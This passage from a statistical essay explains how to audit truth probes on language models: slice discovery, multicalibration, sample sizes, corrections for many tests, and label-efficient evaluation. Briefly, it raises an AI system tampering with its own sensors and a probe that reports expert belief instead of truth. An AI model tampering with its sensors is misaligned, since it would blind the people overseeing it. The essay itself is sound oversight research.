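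Developers mostly use slices that are easy to compute. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations. Almost all the slices came from existing dataset labels or from simple programs that measured things like text length. Keywords are a poor substitute for missing labels. In a set of hotel reviews, the word "location" matched only 6% of the reviews about location, and a longer list of terms such as "walk" and "neighborhood" matched 65%.

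Yang and colleagues' tool, SemSlicer, instead uses a language model to classify each text. It turns a phrase into a question, such as "Is the text related to location?", and can add worked examples from a stronger model. A smaller model then labels every text yes or no. Slicing 6,000 texts cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

SemSlicer's best version had an average F1 score of 76% on 26 slices whose members were already known. F1 combines precision and recall. The score was only 59% on the dataset with the rarest slices, which made up 0.5% to 2.9% of the texts. Still, SemSlicer's slices revealed all seven groups on which the tested models did significantly worse, with one false alarm.

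Very small slices are harder to test. In the earlier example of 100 reversed statements among 100,000, if a language model flags 90 of the reversed statements but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the resulting slice has 2,088 statements. The probe's error rate is about 6% on that slice, but 100% on the real one. A person could remove the wrongly flagged statements by reading all 2,088, which is much less work than reading 100,000.

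### How Domino groups errors

Slice discovery algorithms can find failures that an auditor didn't think to test for. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, count a slice as weak if the model does worse on it than elsewhere by more than a chosen margin. Their algorithm takes a trained classifier and a labelled dataset and returns groups of examples. They applied it to images and brain recordings, but the same steps could work for statements and a probe's classifications.

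1. **Embed.** A neural network turns each item into a vector *z*, with similar items close together. Domino uses networks such as CLIP that place images and text descriptions in the same space.
2. **Group.** The algorithm fits a mixture model, which assumes that each item belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group *S*<sub>j</sub> has a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings and its own frequencies of correct labels *y* and predictions *ŷ*.
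3. **Describe.** The algorithm averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the candidate phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result.

The second step maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

The fit alternates between estimating how likely each item is to belong to each group and updating the groups to match. If *γ* is 0, this is ordinary clustering by meaning. A larger *γ* makes each group more uniform in its labels and predictions, but usually less coherent.

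The formula causes a problem for truth probes because it treats label and prediction as independent within a group. If a subject has equal numbers of true and false statements, half the labels and half the predictions are "true" whether the probe gets every statement right or every one wrong. A single group would fit both cases equally well. The algorithm can expose the reversal only by splitting the subject into true statements the probe classifies as false and false statements it classifies as true. A simple fix would be to replace label and prediction with one variable that records whether the probe was right.

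Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known weak slice. The slice was rare in training, had unreliable labels or lacked a feature the classifier relied on. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Even the rare slices made up 1% to 10% of their class, so 36% is probably optimistic for a divergence set of one statement in a thousand. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give a "false sense of security".

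On natural images, the classifier's own activations were much worse for finding its errors than embeddings from a separate network, except when the classifier relied on a correlated feature. Truth probes often fail by relying on such a feature, so the language model's activations may help find their errors, but an auditor should also try an independent text embedding.

### Putting error and coherence in one objective

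Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, don't assume that a slice forms a round cloud. They link each item to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, setting *q*<sub>ij</sub> to 1 if *j* is among the neighbours of *i* and to 0 otherwise. Each item has a loss *l*<sub>i</sub>, which measures how wrong the prediction was, and a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1. The algorithm chooses the weights that maximise

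$$\sum_i w_i l_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_i w_i \le r n,$$

where *n* is the number of items and *r* limits the slice to a share of the data. The first term favours items with large errors, and the second favours items with links to one another. The highest-weighted items form the slice. To find another, the auditor removes them and runs the algorithm again.

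On a benchmark of 886 settings, 47% to 61% of the ten items this method ranked highest belonged to the known slice, depending on the type of slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. Yu and colleagues also tried their method on a classifier of toxic comments. The classifier recognised 61% of toxic comments overall but only 25% of those in the slice the method found. ChatGPT compared ten comments from the slice with ten other toxic comments and found that those in the slice mostly took a positive attitude towards minority groups. The researchers then checked this finding.

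The size limit *r* is hard to choose when the size of the divergence set is unknown. If *r* is 5% of 100,000 statements, the algorithm returns 5,000 statements, and a reversed subject of 100 statements would make up at most 2% of them.

### Can people tell what a group has in common?

An auditor still has to work out what a discovered group represents. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could do this. They trained an image model to detect objects and produced 60 groups of images, 20 each from Domino, another algorithm called PlaneSpot, and a baseline that picked errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images and described where they thought the model did badly, which produced 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

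The researchers then looked for images that matched each description, whether or not the model had got them wrong. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
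|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference in correctness between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's groups were as easy to describe as Domino's, but about half of the resulting hypotheses were wrong. Across both algorithms, the number of images that fitted a description was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. All three people gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups.

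Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms produce misleading groups because they select for errors. Suppose a probe is right on 970 of 1,000 statements about vaccines. An algorithm could put 20 of the 30 errors into one group. The group would be coherent, since all its statements are about vaccines, and the probe would be wrong on every one. An auditor would then conclude that the probe fails on vaccines, even though it is 97% accurate on them. To avoid this, the auditor has to write down the group's description, collect new statements that fit it without looking at the probe's outputs, and score the probe on those.

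Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, add a comparison with chance. They select properties whose error differences stand out from those of randomly shuffled properties, then check them on separate data. In their samples from two public benchmarks, an existing algorithm found groups with high error rates, but none of the properties they tested passed. The samples were too small to rule out moderate differences.

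### Searching for weak areas of language models

These methods sort an existing dataset, which may contain nothing from the divergence set. Some newer methods generate new questions instead. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, start with 40 Wikipedia paragraphs and use GPT-4o to write multiple-choice questions about each. If a model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the method retrieves similar paragraphs and tests the model on those too. It stops following paragraphs that no longer lead to errors. Eight models got an average of 38% of the questions wrong, compared with 30% for an earlier automated method.

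Turning each paragraph into true and false statements could adapt this method to truth probes. The difficult part would be finding the first error. If one paragraph in a thousand concerns the reversed subject, 40 random paragraphs have only about a 4% chance of including one. If they missed it, the search would follow errors on other subjects and reach the reversed one only if it was close to them. Starting from paragraphs on high-stakes subjects instead would be sensible.

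*EvalTree* (2025) arranges the abilities a benchmark tests into a tree and checks the weak branches on separate questions. On two benchmarks, models scored lower on the weaknesses it identified than on those identified by competing methods. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a tree search to find new failures and groups them into broader failure modes. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for narrow groups of text on which two language models perform differently.

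Some methods use a model's own representations to define the groups. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes errors in terms of concepts a model has learned to recognise, but someone must first supply a suitable list of concepts. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) ask a person whether selected examples belong to the same slice, and use the answers to train a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations. In tests on online comments, the classifier learned slices such as comments about women or Christians from a few hundred answers. Slices defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad", were much harder to learn with the same simple classifier, perhaps because the comments in them share fewer words.

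### What to measure on each slice

An auditor should measure AUROC, calibration and direction on every slice. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the confidence a model states in its forecasts. The two had almost the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence.

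To check direction, the auditor must decide which end of the probe's scale means "true" before testing and keep it fixed. Choosing the better-scoring end separately for each subset would turn an AUROC of 0.02 into 0.98 and hide the failure the auditor is looking for.

| AUROC on the slice | Scores on the slice | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Calibrated | None visible |
| Near 1 | All too high or too low | The cut-off is wrong for this slice |
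| Near 0.5 | Often confident | The probe has no useful information here, or reads something unrelated to truth |
| Near 0 | Often confident | The probe reads truth backwards |

An AUROC computed on combined subjects can be misleading. Suppose a probe scores true statements 0.9 and false ones 0.6 on one subject, but 0.4 and 0.1 on another. Its AUROC is 1 on each subject. If the subjects are equally large and half the statements in each are true, the combined AUROC is 0.75, because true statements on the second subject score below false ones on the first. AUROC also requires both true and false items, so the auditor may have to write some. Only 7 of the 29 datasets in *Latent Undertow* (2026) had enough of both to compute a separate AUROC.

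That study also held out whole datasets, training probes on 28, testing them on the remaining one and repeating this for all 29 without adjusting the cut-off. This is a harder test than holding out random statements, which leaves every subject in the training data. More flexible probes did better overall, but the simple linear probe found the largest share of positive cases in the InjecAgent dataset. *Believe It or Not* used the same design with 60 small domains. One drawback is that each round trains a different probe, so the results measure how well the training method generalises, and the final probe still needs its own test.

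Some failures become clear only when the probe is tested on statements that have two properties at once. Suppose a test set has 1,000 negated statements and 100 statements about infant doses, and 10 statements are both. If the probe gets those 10 wrong and 2% of the others wrong, it is 97% accurate on negated statements and 88% accurate on infant doses. Its 0% accuracy on the 10 statements that are both is visible only if they are scored separately.

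Poor performance on a combination of properties may also be due to just one of them. Repantis and colleagues had a language model look up codes in linked tables. The error rate was 72.5% on questions that needed many lookups and were worded indirectly. But it was 65% on all questions that needed many lookups and 7.5% on the rest, so most of the difficulty came from the lookups. The auditor should therefore compare each combination with the larger slices that contain it. Ten yes-or-no properties produce 180 two-way combinations, many of them with few examples, so the auditor soon runs short of labels.

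As in Jayabahu's ally-and-rival game, the most informative combinations separate truth from something else the probe might be detecting. von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which true statements tended to be less likely than false ones and to go against the user's instructions. Some existing probes that had previously done well scored below chance. The researchers' own probe, which they trained on data that separated these properties, reached an AUROC of 0.98.

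### Multicalibration

Calibration errors in opposite directions can cancel out when two subsets are pooled, whereas accuracy errors are only diluted. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked at answers to computer-security questions that a predictor had scored between 70% and 80%. The average score was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so the predictor seemed well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the other answers.

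Multicalibration requires correct calibration in every group of a specified collection, including groups that overlap. Let *f*(*x*) be the score of statement *x*, and let *y* be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For a group *g* and a score *v*, the calibration gap is

$$\Delta_{v,g} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y - f(x) \mid f(x)=v,\; x \in g\,\right].$$

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, call a predictor approximately multicalibrated if every group satisfies

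$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_{v,g}^2 \mid x \in g\right] < \frac{\alpha}{P(g)},$$

where *P*(*g*) is the group's share of the data and *α* is a chosen tolerance.

An algorithm can correct a predictor that fails this condition. It rounds the scores to a grid and finds the combination of group and score where the squared gap, multiplied by the share of data affected, is largest. It then replaces that score with the observed frequency of true statements, and repeats until all the groups pass. For example, if a probe gives 0.9 to 50 statements about infant doses and only 5 are true, the algorithm changes their score to 0.1. It can also raise low scores on true statements. This would repair a reversed slice without retraining the probe, but only if the collection includes infant doses and the labels are right.

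Detommaso and colleagues form groups by clustering the questions and by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about them. Some combinations of group and score contain few examples, so the corrections can overfit. Fedorova and colleagues add groups based on features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty. On four question sets, adding these groups reduced mean squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone.

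The guarantee is weak for small groups, because the permitted error rises as *P*(*g*) falls. The average squared gap is at most 1, which it reaches when the probe is always certain and always wrong on a group. With *α* = 0.01 and a group that makes up 0.1% of the data, the permitted error is 10, so even a probe that bad passes. To rule it out, *α* must be no larger than 0.001. Detommaso and colleagues' upper limit on the number of corrections, 4/*α*², then rises from 40,000 to 4 million, although the algorithm may stop much sooner. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced the idea, also limits its guarantee to sufficiently large groups.

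Multicalibration gives no guarantee about a subject outside the collection. In a small example from Fedorova and colleagues, the predictor gives a score of 0.2 to an item whose true probability is 0.6, and the algorithm never corrects the score because the item belongs to no group. Adding every possible subset to the collection would be impractical, because some subsets contain only one statement, and calibrating all of those would require a label for every statement. The labelled data must also resemble the data the predictor will be used on. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor calibrated on trivia may do badly on politics.

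### When the labels are wrong

All these methods depend on labels. Domino uses them directly, Yu and colleagues use them to compute the loss, and Song and colleagues take them from Wikipedia. Random mistakes in the labels make a failure harder to see. If half the statements in a slice are true and a share *η* of the labels is flipped at random, the measured AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}.$$

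With 30% of the labels wrong, a perfect probe scores 0.7 and a completely reversed one scores 0.3. With half the labels wrong, both score 0.5.

Systematic mistakes in the labels are worse, because a probe that reads what experts believe, like the human simulator in the vault example, will score perfectly on a slice where the experts and their labels are wrong. Multicalibration would adjust a truthful probe to match the wrong labels. Dividing the data more finely doesn't help, because the labels are wrong in every subset of the slice.

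Some claims, such as forecasts, get reliable labels later, so researchers can test the readings a probe gave when nobody could yet judge those claims. But many high-stakes questions, such as whether an AI system has tampered with its own sensors, may never get a reliable label.

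## How many labelled examples a test needs

Where reliable labels exist, experts usually have to supply them, and the number of labels an auditor needs depends heavily on how the auditor picks the statements. In the example of 100 reversed statements among 100,000, that number ranges from about 1,000 to more than 130,000.

In the original example, the probe misjudged every statement in the slice. A reversed probe would more plausibly still make random errors at its usual 2% rate, and a random error on a reversed statement gives the right verdict. That makes *q* 98%, while *p* stays at 0.1% and *b* at 2%.

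### Labelling statements at random

A randomly drawn statement belongs to the slice and has a wrong verdict with probability *pq* = 0.001 × 0.98 = 0.00098. The chance that *n* draws include no such statement is (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-pq)} \approx \frac{3}{pq} = \frac{3}{0.00098} \approx 3{,}060.$$

With about 3,060 labels, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error on the reversed subject. The same sample also contains about 3,060 × 0.999 × 0.02 ≈ 61 ordinary errors, so the auditor gets a list of about 64 errors, of which perhaps three concern the reversed subject. To notice what the errors on that subject have in common, the auditor needs at least two of them, and the chance of drawing that many is only about 80%.

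The auditor could instead look for a rise in the overall error rate. A healthy probe is wrong on 2.000% of statements and the faulty one on 2.096%. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over a healthy probe (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching the faulty one (the power). The test is one-sided, because only a higher error rate matters. The usual formula then gives

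$$n = \left[\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} + 0.842\sqrt{0.02096 \times 0.97904}}{0.00096}\right]^2 \approx 134{,}000.$$

The top 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors above the mean, and the top 20% lies more than 0.842 above it. The required number of labels exceeds the whole collection of 100,000, so the auditor would have to gather more statements of the same kind. The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the healthy rate is exactly 2%. If the auditor had to estimate that rate from a second sample, each sample would need about 270,000 labels.

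### Testing each known subject

Suppose the 100,000 statements divide into 1,000 known subjects of 100 statements each, and the reversed slice is one of these subjects. On any other subject, where 2% of verdicts are wrong, the probability that three randomly chosen verdicts are all wrong is 0.02³ = 0.000008.

The auditor is running 1,000 tests, so a 5% false-alarm rate on each would produce about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves a limit of 0.00005 for each. The probability of getting three wrong verdicts out of three by chance is 0.02³ = 0.000008, which is below this limit, while the probability for two out of two is 0.02² = 0.0004, which is too high. On the reversed subject, all three verdicts are wrong with probability 0.98³, or 94%. Three labels per subject are therefore enough, or 3,000 in all.

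The auditor can stop testing a subject at the first correct verdict, because the rule flags a subject only if all three verdicts are wrong. A healthy subject then takes 1.02 labels on average, and the total number of labels falls to about 1,020 with no change in either error rate. A fourth label is also worth using, because flagging any subject with at least three wrong verdicts out of four catches the reversed one 99.8% of the time, and the false-alarm rate of 0.00003 is still within the limit.

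Milder failures take more labels. If the probe is wrong on 30% of a subject, 21 labels are enough, with five errors as the threshold for an alarm. The chance of five or more errors on a healthy subject is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{21}\binom{21}{k}\,0.02^k\,0.98^{21-k} \approx 0.0000471 + 0.0000026 + 0.0000001 = 0.0000498,$$

which is just inside the limit. A threshold of four would raise it to 0.0007. On the faulty subject, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four errors are 0.0006, 0.0050, 0.0215, 0.0585 and 0.1128. They add up to 0.1984, so the test succeeds 80% of the time. With 20 labels it would succeed only 76% of the time.

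| Verdicts wrong on the faulty subject | Rule for an alarm | False-alarm rate per healthy subject | Chance of detection | Labels for 1,000 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3 of 3 wrong | 0.000008 | 94% | 3,000 |
| 50% | at least 4 of 10 wrong | 0.000031 | 83% | 10,000 |
| 30% | at least 5 of 21 wrong | 0.0000498 | 80% | 21,000 |

The savings depend on having roughly the right subjects. If the auditor knows only 100 broader subjects of 1,000 statements each, the reversed statements make up a tenth of one of them, and the probe's error rate there is 11.6%. Detecting this error rate takes about 90 labels per subject, or 9,000 in total, which is still far below 134,000.

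Three wrong verdicts on a subject show that the probe has a problem there, but they don't show whether its verdicts are reversed or random, because three random verdicts would all be wrong one time in eight. Once the auditor has picked a subject, five new verdicts that are all wrong would be decent evidence of reversal, since five random verdicts would all be wrong only 3% of the time.

Published audits of medical models need far more labelled examples than the first row of the table suggests, mainly because they look for small differences. *KAISEN* (2026) simulated how many patients per group an audit needs to detect a gap of 0.05 in a measure of unequal error rates. With 8,000 per group, the power was 73%. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark had that many, and the median subgroup had 308. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*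 (2026), only 57 of 156 subgroups were large enough for an adequate test. The number of labels needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so an auditor can detect a total reversal in a group far too small to show a difference of a few percentage points.

The same study found that tests based on the bell curve had badly wrong error rates in small groups and became more reliable at around 200 items. The exact binomial sums used above avoid this problem, but even an exact test needs a minimum group size, which *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls a resolution limit. With 1,000 subjects and the Bonferroni correction, the test can never flag a subject with only two labelled statements, even if the probe gets both wrong.

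### Corrections for many tests

Bonferroni is a common choice. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with everyone outside it and applies the correction to the *p*-values. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing is wrong. The Holm–Bonferroni version, which *meval* (2025) uses, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. With 1,000 subjects and one fault, the difference between the two methods is negligible.

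False-discovery control limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* at which the *p*-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and flags every result up to that rank.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure saves labels when many subjects are faulty. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 subjects are reversed and the auditor labels two statements in each subject. Two wrong verdicts have a *p*-value of 0.0004, which is too high for Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg flags every subject with two wrong verdicts if there are at least eight of them, because 0.05 × 8/1,000 = 0.0004. On average, about 19 reversed subjects and 0.4 healthy ones would have two wrong verdicts. If only one subject is reversed, however, the procedure is as strict as Bonferroni and two labels are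 again too few.

*Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) warns that *p*-values for different subgroups can depend on one another, which violates the assumptions of standard procedures such as Benjamini–Hochberg. Overlapping slices, such as "medicine" and "negated statements", have this problem because they share some labels. The Bonferroni correction remains valid under any dependence.

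A correction for 1,000 subjects named in advance does not cover one that the auditor thinks of only after reading the errors. *meval* calls choosing a subject this way "hypothesizing after the results are known". Suppose the auditor reads the 64 errors in the random sample and notices that the probe got all three of the sample's statements about infant doses wrong. If infant doses had been the only subject under test, the *p*-value would be 0.000008. But the auditor could have noticed any shared topic, phrase or format. If 100,000 possible descriptions each fit three statements in the sample, we would expect the probe to get all three wrong for about 0.8 of them by chance.

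As with groups that an algorithm finds, the auditor has to test the description on new statements. That test has only one hypothesis, so the 5% significance threshold doesn't have to be divided, and two wrong verdicts out of two give a *p*-value of 0.0004. The new test needs far fewer labelled examples than the search that suggested the description, and it is the only part of the evidence with a valid *p*-value.

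### AUROC in a small slice

The binomial tests count wrong verdicts, so they need a fixed cut-off. An auditor who suspects that the cut-off itself is wrong for a slice would want its AUROC, and that is harder to estimate. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC of *A* with *n*<sub>1</sub> true and *n*<sub>0</sub> false statements:

$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0},$$

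$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

*The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, expected an AUROC of 0.75 with 41 patients in one group and 152 in the other, which gives a standard error of 0.047 and a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.84. At the same AUROC, the interval for a slice with 10 true and 10 false statements would be 0.53 to 0.97. Labelling all 100 statements in a slice would narrow it only to between 0.65 and 0.85.

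Higher precision may be impossible in a slice of that size. According to *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022), a test with an AUROC of 0.9 needs 412 cases, split evenly between the two classes, for an 80% chance of showing that its AUROC is above 0.85.

The formula understates the uncertainty for a reversed slice. If a probe ranks three true statements below three false ones, the measured AUROC is 0 and the formula gives a standard error of 0. But random scores would produce that ranking once in 20 tries, because there are 20 equally likely ways to place three true statements among six positions. To get this probability below 0.00005 by ranking alone, the auditor needs nine true and nine false statements, which random scores would reverse completely once in 48,620 tries. The ranking test therefore needs six times as many labels as the verdict-counting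 test, partly because it compares the probe with guessing rather than with a probe that is right 98% of the time.

Intervals can also be too narrow in less extreme cases. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on credit ratings, found that nominal 95% intervals for AUROC contained the true value less than 95% of the time when there were 15 or fewer defaulting borrowers.

Fitting one statistical model to all the slices together can make these estimates more stable. *Model-based metrics* (2021) found that such estimates reduced the error in AUROC most for the smallest groups. I would not rely on them here, though, because an estimate that uses data from other slices may understate a reversal confined to one slice.

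### When some labels are wrong

If experts mislabel 5% of statements at random, a healthy probe appears wrong on 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8% of statements. The probability of three apparent errors in a row on a healthy subject is then 0.0003, which is above the Bonferroni limit. The chance of a false alarm on at least one of the 999 healthy subjects is about 27%.

Four apparent errors out of four would pass the limit, but the reversed subject shows all four only 75% of the time, because its apparent error rate has fallen to 93.2%. Using six labels with a threshold of five restores the chance of detection to 94%. A 5% label error rate therefore doubles the number of labels needed, from 3,000 to 6,000. Having a second expert check only the apparent errors may take less work, since most subjects have none. Neither remedy helps if the experts share the probe's mistake on a subject.

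### Spending labels where errors cost most

All these tests treat the subjects alike, but the auditor may care much more about infant doses than about film trivia. The auditor could therefore divide the false-alarm allowance unevenly. Suppose ten of the 1,000 subjects are high-stakes and share half of the 5%, or 0.0025 each. Detecting a 30% error rate in one of them then takes 14 labels instead of 21, and three errors are enough to flag it. The other 990 subjects get 0.000025 each, and three wrong verdicts out of three are still enough to flag one.

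The auditor may also want more than 80% power on those subjects, since the usual thresholds are only conventions. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* (Nicholls, 2014) traces the 5% level to R. A. Fisher, who illustrated it with cabbage yields, and argues that a one-in-twenty risk may be unacceptable when lives are at stake. In 1997, Grand Forks, North Dakota, set its levees at 51 feet after forecasters predicted that the Red River would reach 49. The forecasters did not report the margin of error, which was nine feet either way, and the river reached 54 feet.

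If the aim is to estimate the total cost of a probe's errors, there is an optimal way to divide the labels. The classical rule, Neyman allocation, gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size times the spread of its outcomes. For errors with unequal costs, the spread has to include the cost *c*<sub>h</sub> of an error in group *h*. If the group has *N*<sub>h</sub> statements and an error rate of *e*<sub>h</sub>, its number of labels should be

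$$m_h \propto N_h\, c_h \sqrt{e_h(1-e_h)}.$$

If a test set has 20,000 statements where an error means a loss of 10 units and 80,000 where it means a loss of 1, and both groups have the same error rate, the first group should get 200,000/280,000 of the labels, or 71%, although it has only 20% of the statements.

In the infant-dose example, each error in the slice adds a loss of 1,000 units. If error rates are equal inside and outside the slice, the rule would assign 1,500 of 3,000 labels to it. The slice has only 100 statements, so the auditor should label all of them and use the remaining 2,900 labels elsewhere. Proportional sampling would put only three labels in the slice. For a healthy probe with an expected loss of about 4,000 units, the standard error would then be about 8,000 units, compared with about 260 if the whole slice is labelled.

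The error rates *e*<sub>h</sub> are unknown beforehand, so the auditor has to guess them. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a smaller model for this. They sample ten of its answers to each question, group the questions by how much the answers vary in meaning, and label more questions in groups where the answers disagree. This needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling for the same precision.

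This kind of allocation could fail for a truth probe. If the auditor used the probe's own confidence to guess where errors are likely, a slice on which the probe is confidently reversed would get very few labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, observed a similar problem with human ratings of chatbot answers, where unequal allocation sometimes increased the error because human judgements varied even when the automatic scores were confident. Liu, Liu and colleagues protect against this by adding a constant to every group's estimated spread, so that every group gets some labels. Allocating labels by stakes first, and by predicted difficulty only within each level of stakes, would be safer still.

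### Active testing

Active testing chooses individual statements instead of groups. It uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the loss on each statement, and is more likely to pick statements with a higher predicted loss. This sample contains too many errors, so the method reweights the results. In the simplest version, a statement that was ten times as likely to be picked as under random sampling counts for a tenth as much. The estimate of average loss is then unbiased (right on average over repeated samples), even if the surrogate is poor.

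Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation enough to make active testing practical for large models. They built the surrogate by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt, and they did not update the surrogate during testing. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate could guide the testing of a 70-billion-parameter model. On text classification tasks, the method typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% for the same number of labels.

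For a truth probe, the gain depends on whether the surrogate is right where the probe is wrong. If it is, the method uses its predictions to pick more statements from the reversed slice for labelling. If both share the mistake, the method rarely picks statements from the slice, and each error it does find there carries a large weight. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is usually a little too low and occasionally far too high. The auditor also can't locate the errors from an average loss, so someone still has to examine them by subject.

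Wrong labels are especially harmful because a confident surrogate makes the method select statements whose recorded label looks surprising. Berrada and colleagues had one clear failure, on a set of film-review sentences. They found that 75% of the 45 examples on which the model under test had the highest loss were mislabelled, and the method worked again once they removed the high-loss examples.

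### Combining a cheap judge with expert labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a cheap automatic judge on every statement and expert labels on a few. Let *Z* be 1 if an expert finds the probe's verdict wrong, and let *g* be the judge's opinion on the same question. With *L* labelled and *U* unlabelled statements, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (Z - \lambda g).$$

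The first term is the judge's average, and the second corrects it. The constant *λ* controls how much weight the judge gets. Suppose *λ* is 1 and the judge marks 3.0% of the unlabelled verdicts as wrong. On 1,000 verdicts that experts also checked, the judge marks 3.2% as wrong and the experts mark 2.2%. The judge marks about one percentage point too many as wrong, so the corrected estimate is 2.0%. For any fixed *λ*, the estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the judge is.

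The correction also works for a single slice, as long as the expert labels come from it. Suppose the judge shares the probe's mistake about infant doses and marks only 5% of the unlabelled verdicts there as wrong. If experts check ten verdicts from the slice and find all ten wrong, but the judge marked only one of those ten as wrong, the estimated error rate rises to 5% + (100% − 10%) = 95%. A correction computed from the whole collection would miss these errors, because 1,000 random labels include only about one from the slice.

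An unbiased estimate may still be no more precise than one from expert labels alone. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out when a judge is worth using. With *λ* at 1, a very cheap judge helps only if its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the expert ratings. For a probe that is wrong 2% of the time, that variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so the judge has to agree with the experts on more than 98% of statements, which means being wrong about as rarely as the probe. On a slice where half the verdicts are wrong, the variance is 0.25, and a judge that disagrees with the experts less than a quarter of the time can help.

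A good judge can make labelling much cheaper. If it disagrees with the experts on 0.5% of statements and costs a hundredth as much, then by the formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues, experts should label 5.9% of the statements, and the total cost is about 35% of what expert labels alone would cost for the same precision. They also derive an active version, which sends a statement to an expert more often when the judge is likely to be wrong about it.

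Simpler methods provide some of the same savings. Liu, Zou and colleagues sorted items into ten bins by automatic score, drew labels from each bin in proportion to its size and averaged the results. Adding the best fixed prediction-powered correction reduced mean squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. A more elaborate method, which used early labels to decide where to collect later ones, improved estimates for 17 of 19 question-answering systems. But its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, so an auditor who relied on them would get more false alarms than planned. Proportional sampling from score bins is the better place to start.

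### Failures too rare to sample

If a failure occurs once in a million inputs, then by the rule of three above, a test needs about three million samples to be likely to include it at least once. Rare-event methods reduce this number by making the failure more common in the sample and then correcting the estimate for that change.

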